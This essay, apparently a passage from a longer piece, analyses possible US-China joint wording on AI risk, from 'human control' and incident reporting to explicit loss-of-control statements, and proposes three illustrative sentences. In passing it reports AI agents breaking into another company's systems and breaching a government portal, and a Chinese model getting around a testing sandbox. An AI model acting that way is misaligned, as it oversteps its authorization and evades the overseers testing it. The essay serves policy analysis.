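| Wording | Names loss of control? | Implies domestic rules? | Implies slowing down? | Supports restrictions on China? | Nearest text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Only as something to avoid | Weakly | No | No | Xi's remarks in 2026; Bessent on "human judgment" |
| Prevent accidents and report incidents | Depends on what counts as an incident | Yes, since companies must report first | No | Slightly, if reports expose Chinese models | The incident channel of September 2026 |
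| Stop misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors | No | Yes, such as screening customers | Possibly, for open-weight models | Yes, through open-weight models | Bletchley Declaration, with many others |
| Keep humans in nuclear decisions | No | No, it concerns only armed forces | No | No | The two readouts of November 2024 |
| "Risks and benefits" | No | No | No | No | The parallel texts of September 2026 |
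| Frontier AI could escape human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less if it covers American models | Bletchley's "issues of control", with many others |

Xi's preferred phrase, that AI "always remains under human control", is probably the most useful of the mild ones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure this. Bessent's "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" is similar, so Washington could probably sign some version of Xi's phrase.

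People who think AI could kill millions and people who find that idea absurd can both endorse the phrase about human control, because it doesn't require them to agree on how dangerous AI is. It also doesn't specify which humans should have control, so the Communist Party can take it to mean the Party, and an American company can take it to mean its own engineers.

"Risks and benefits" commits its signatories to even less, since the same words would fit any medicine.

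Wording about incidents implies more regulation than the other mild phrases, even though it sounds technical. A government can't warn another about an accident that its own companies haven't reported to it. An American president who promised prompt warnings would need companies to report accidents to the government, voluntarily or by law.

Beijing might find a sentence about misuse harder to accept than one about human control, although misuse looks like natural common ground because neither government has to accuse the other or itself. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two countries to cooperate on keeping biological and chemical weapons out of the hands of "bad actors" and on preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their developers can't screen the people who download them. Frudd reported that Bessent told CNBC in November that "any SI-based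 attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". An American official who agreed with Bessent could argue that China breaks a promise to prevent misuse every time one of its companies publishes a powerful model.

At Bletchley, both governments accepted a nearly explicit statement that frontier AI could escape control, but they have never accepted one bilaterally.

Chinese institutions have gone further. The country's first AI safety framework, published in September 2024, said nobody could rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,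 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the warning as the journal's own view, and that *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down.

Beijing evidently permits the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but it has more reason to hesitate over making that claim jointly with a government that restricts its access to chips. The current US administration has not yet made the claim.

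### The nuclear sentence of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they agreed on the only bilateral wording so far about AI and a specific catastrophic danger. According to the American readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need "to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

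Sullivan, Biden's adviser, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In the version of his article printed in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he gives two reasons why it was harder to agree on than it looks. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia, one of China's closest partners, had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

China's resistance to nuclear arms talks was probably another obstacle. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A country with the smaller arsenal has reason to avoid any discussion that might lead to limits, and American officials had been pressing Beijing for months to start one. Such a country may object even to a sentence without commitments if it expects further demands to follow.

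But agreeing to the sentence required little of either government. Neither had to regulate a company, delay a model, open a laboratory to inspection or change its position on chips. The United States, along with Britain and France, had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Xi did not appear to want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war, and the Party closely guards its command of the armed forces.

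The sentence promises that people will not hand a particular decision to a machine. It does not also cover AI escaping control, so a government could keep the nuclear promise and still lose control of a model in a commercial data centre.

Very little followed for a year and a half. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. According to the newspaper, shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel that month.

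### What "super intelligence" concedes

In September 2026 the two governments couldn't fully agree on what to call the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao summarised the American fact sheet a little more narrowly, as an agreement to use the term when defining "relevant emerging technologies".

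China's Foreign Ministry politely avoided adopting the American term. A spokesperson said on 26 September that China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it did. Trump later claimed that Xi liked the name, but the official Chinese record of their November meeting still uses "AI".

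Trump thinks the term is "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reported. His reasons for choosing it are unrelated to danger.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that would far surpass people in nearly every field, and many who use the word, including in China, do so to warn about it. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put safety first and said countries with advanced AI had a greater obligation to prevent "the reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules". The newspaper noted that his views weren't necessarily its own.

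Trump's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general removes the term's warning, because it no longer refers only to the systems that frighten people. It also makes a bill to ban superintelligence sound like a bill to ban AI. By using the term this way, the administration concedes that the technology is powerful but takes no position on whether people can control it.

However, a leader who praises AI's power will find the question of control harder to avoid than one who calls it clever software. According to VOA, Trump told the APEC leaders, "It's super intelligence, but we have to watch it." The next day he worried aloud that it "may be too super".

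### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar with a background in arms control, has proposed starting with definitions. He directs a centre for research on science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Liu, 2024) gives his impressions of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on nuclear strategy.

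Just after the September summit, he argued that the new dialogue should first build a common understanding of the risks, and trust could then grow from there. The South Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, reported three questions that he wanted the two sides to answer in the same terms:

- How autonomous must a system's behaviour be before it counts as dangerous?
- Which actions by a model count as a security incident?
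- When risks grow, at what point should developers slow or stop training?

Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for fixed red lines. He prefers a system in which the two countries adjust their level of response as the danger changes. He says this would not require them to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. He also wants the arrangement to survive if their competition gets worse.

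Judged by the four tests, his proposal is bolder than its modest wording suggests. Defining dangerous autonomy would mean naming something close to loss of control, and his question about training raises the possibility of slowing down, which neither government has accepted. He protects China on the fourth test by keeping models' parameters out of the discussion. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because many top American models are closed to outsiders.

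Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, and Beijing has not adopted his plan. But his institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, so the ministry would probably tolerate the proposal. Washington might object to the demand that American companies go first, but it could accept the vocabulary without that demand.

Scholars have been working on such a vocabulary for years. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The reports are not binding, but they give officials a draft to start from and show where a translation might mislead.

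### What should trigger a warning

The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but haven't said publicly what makes one serious. VOA asked several American experts, none of whom speaks for the US government, what might count.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested the trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected officials to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital.

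Triolo's threshold depends on what the system did, and Chan's on how much damage followed. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. It might not meet Chan's, because the damage was small. A near miss with no victims would therefore produce a warning only under Triolo's rule.

The choice of threshold also affects what the governments acknowledge. If they adopted Triolo's, they would have to state in an agreed text that an AI agent can do things nobody authorised. They could adopt Chan's without taking a position on loss of control, since a hospital shutdown is serious whether a criminal, a bug or a runaway agent caused it.

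Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, news of it should reach both leaders quickly.

Officials could combine these suggestions into levels of response like the ones Liu wants. Technical staff might exchange messages about a break-in that did no damage, ministries might take over if a hospital's systems failed, and the leaders would speak if the incident involved nuclear command. Officials would have to add a rule for third countries, because under Triolo's threshold an American AI agent that breached an Australian government portal, as one did this year, would not trigger a warning to Beijing.

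Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

### What people can sign when they don't hold office

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much stronger language than their governments have. In March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed in Beijing on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The group compared the cooperation it wanted to Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

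The scientists spoke for themselves. They had no voters to face or chip controls to defend, and organisers tend to invite people who already worry about the danger. Their agreement shows that an explicit text in English and Chinese is possible, but it is weak evidence that a trade negotiator could accept one.

In 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, also published a joint article on reducing the risks of military AI. They had better access to governments than most scientists have. Their subject was close to the one Biden and Xi settled on four years later, but that doesn't show that the article influenced the negotiators.

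Much of the unofficial work in 2026 has gone into finding wording that makes catastrophic AI risk politically easier to acknowledge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests that the two countries could see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors, according to CISS. Another article from CISS recommends organising the official dialogue around three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems and systemic risks. The term "malfunction" is useful because it can cover a loss of control while sounding like an ordinary engineering problem.

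On the American side, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Americans argued that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". An administration that wanted to sign a text could use that argument almost unchanged. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, is blunter and wants the official dialogue to discuss humans losing control of the most advanced models.

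CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Brian Tse, who runs the safety organisation Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and prioritise them. If he is right, the drafters' main problem is finding a framing that both governments can defend.

### Three illustrative sentences

No official has proposed the following sentences. They are illustrations, from weakest to strongest.

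- Mild: "The two sides recognise that advanced AI brings risks as well as benefits, and agree that it should remain under human control."
- Factual: "The two sides note that AI systems developed in both countries have acted outside the limits set by their operators, and will promptly notify each other when such an incident could cause serious harm."
- Explicit: "The two sides recognise that the most capable AI systems, including their own, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and that winning a race to build such systems would not protect either country."

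| Sentence | Names loss of control? | Implies domestic rules? | Implies slowing down? | Supports restrictions on China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Only as something to avoid | Weakly | No | No |
| Factual | Yes, as something that has begun to happen on a small scale | Yes, on reporting | Not directly | Slightly, though it covers both countries |
| Explicit | Yes, with its possible consequences | Strongly | Yes | Somewhat, though it covers both countries |

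Trump and Xi could sign the mild sentence now because it only combines phrases their governments already use, but neither would learn much from seeing the other accept it.

The factual sentence describes what has already happened. Many officials doubt that AI will ever escape control permanently, but they can hardly dispute that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Each government would admit something about its own industry without having to predict a catastrophe. Beijing would still find this uncomfortable, because Chinese officials have preferred to illustrate the danger with American models. Washington would have to explain how it will get the reports.

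The explicit sentence contains the claim that safety advocates most want, but it contradicts Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins". Beijing would probably ask for a concession on chips in return, and American opponents of regulation would take the sentence as confirmation of their fears.

Drafters could try to limit the fourth drawback by adding that the statement does not change either side's position on trade or export controls. Washington would like this more than Beijing would, because Beijing would seem to be tolerating the controls. The two governments solved a similar problem in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 by setting out their disagreements in separate paragraphs and their common ground in others. Similarly, China could record its objection to the chip controls, and the United States its reasons for them, in the same document as an agreed sentence on AI.

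### Whether a narrow text leads anywhere

Both capitals accept "human control" and "risks and benefits" largely because a person can agree to them while believing that AI will never escape anybody's control. Signing these phrases therefore doesn't commit either government to the important claim, which is that systems now under development might escape control, with terrible results. If drafters keep removing whatever offends either side, they may remove that claim and still announce a success.

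Diplomats usually reply that a narrow text gives them something to build on. Sullivan called the 2024 agreement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the two governments could agree to. If he is right, accepting a weak text gives up little, because a stronger one isn't available.

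The best evidence that the two governments can broaden a narrow text is the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, they extended this to all major military operations in 2026, after the US had changed presidents.

But it took two years, and the order of events doesn't show that the earlier sentence helped. The talks had lapsed until Mythos frightened people. The new understanding is also less formal, because neither government has put it in writing. On 30 September, between the two autumn summits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. That doesn't necessarily conflict with human involvement in major operations, but the two governments haven't said where the limit lies.

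The agreement has also expanded only to more kinds of military decision, and it still does not cover systems that act without permission. Officials could spend years adding drones and then cyber weapons to it without ever addressing loss of control, while citing each addition as progress on AI safety. Bessent already counts the military understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip, The Straits Times reported.

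A text about incidents seems more likely to lead to the difficult claim, at least if officials choose a threshold like Triolo's. Each warning would concern a system that did something its operators hadn't authorised, and the officials handling it would have to describe what happened. After a dozen such warnings, they might see a sentence about escaping control as a summary of their own files. If no warnings arrive, neither government will know whether the other had no incidents to report or chose not to report them.
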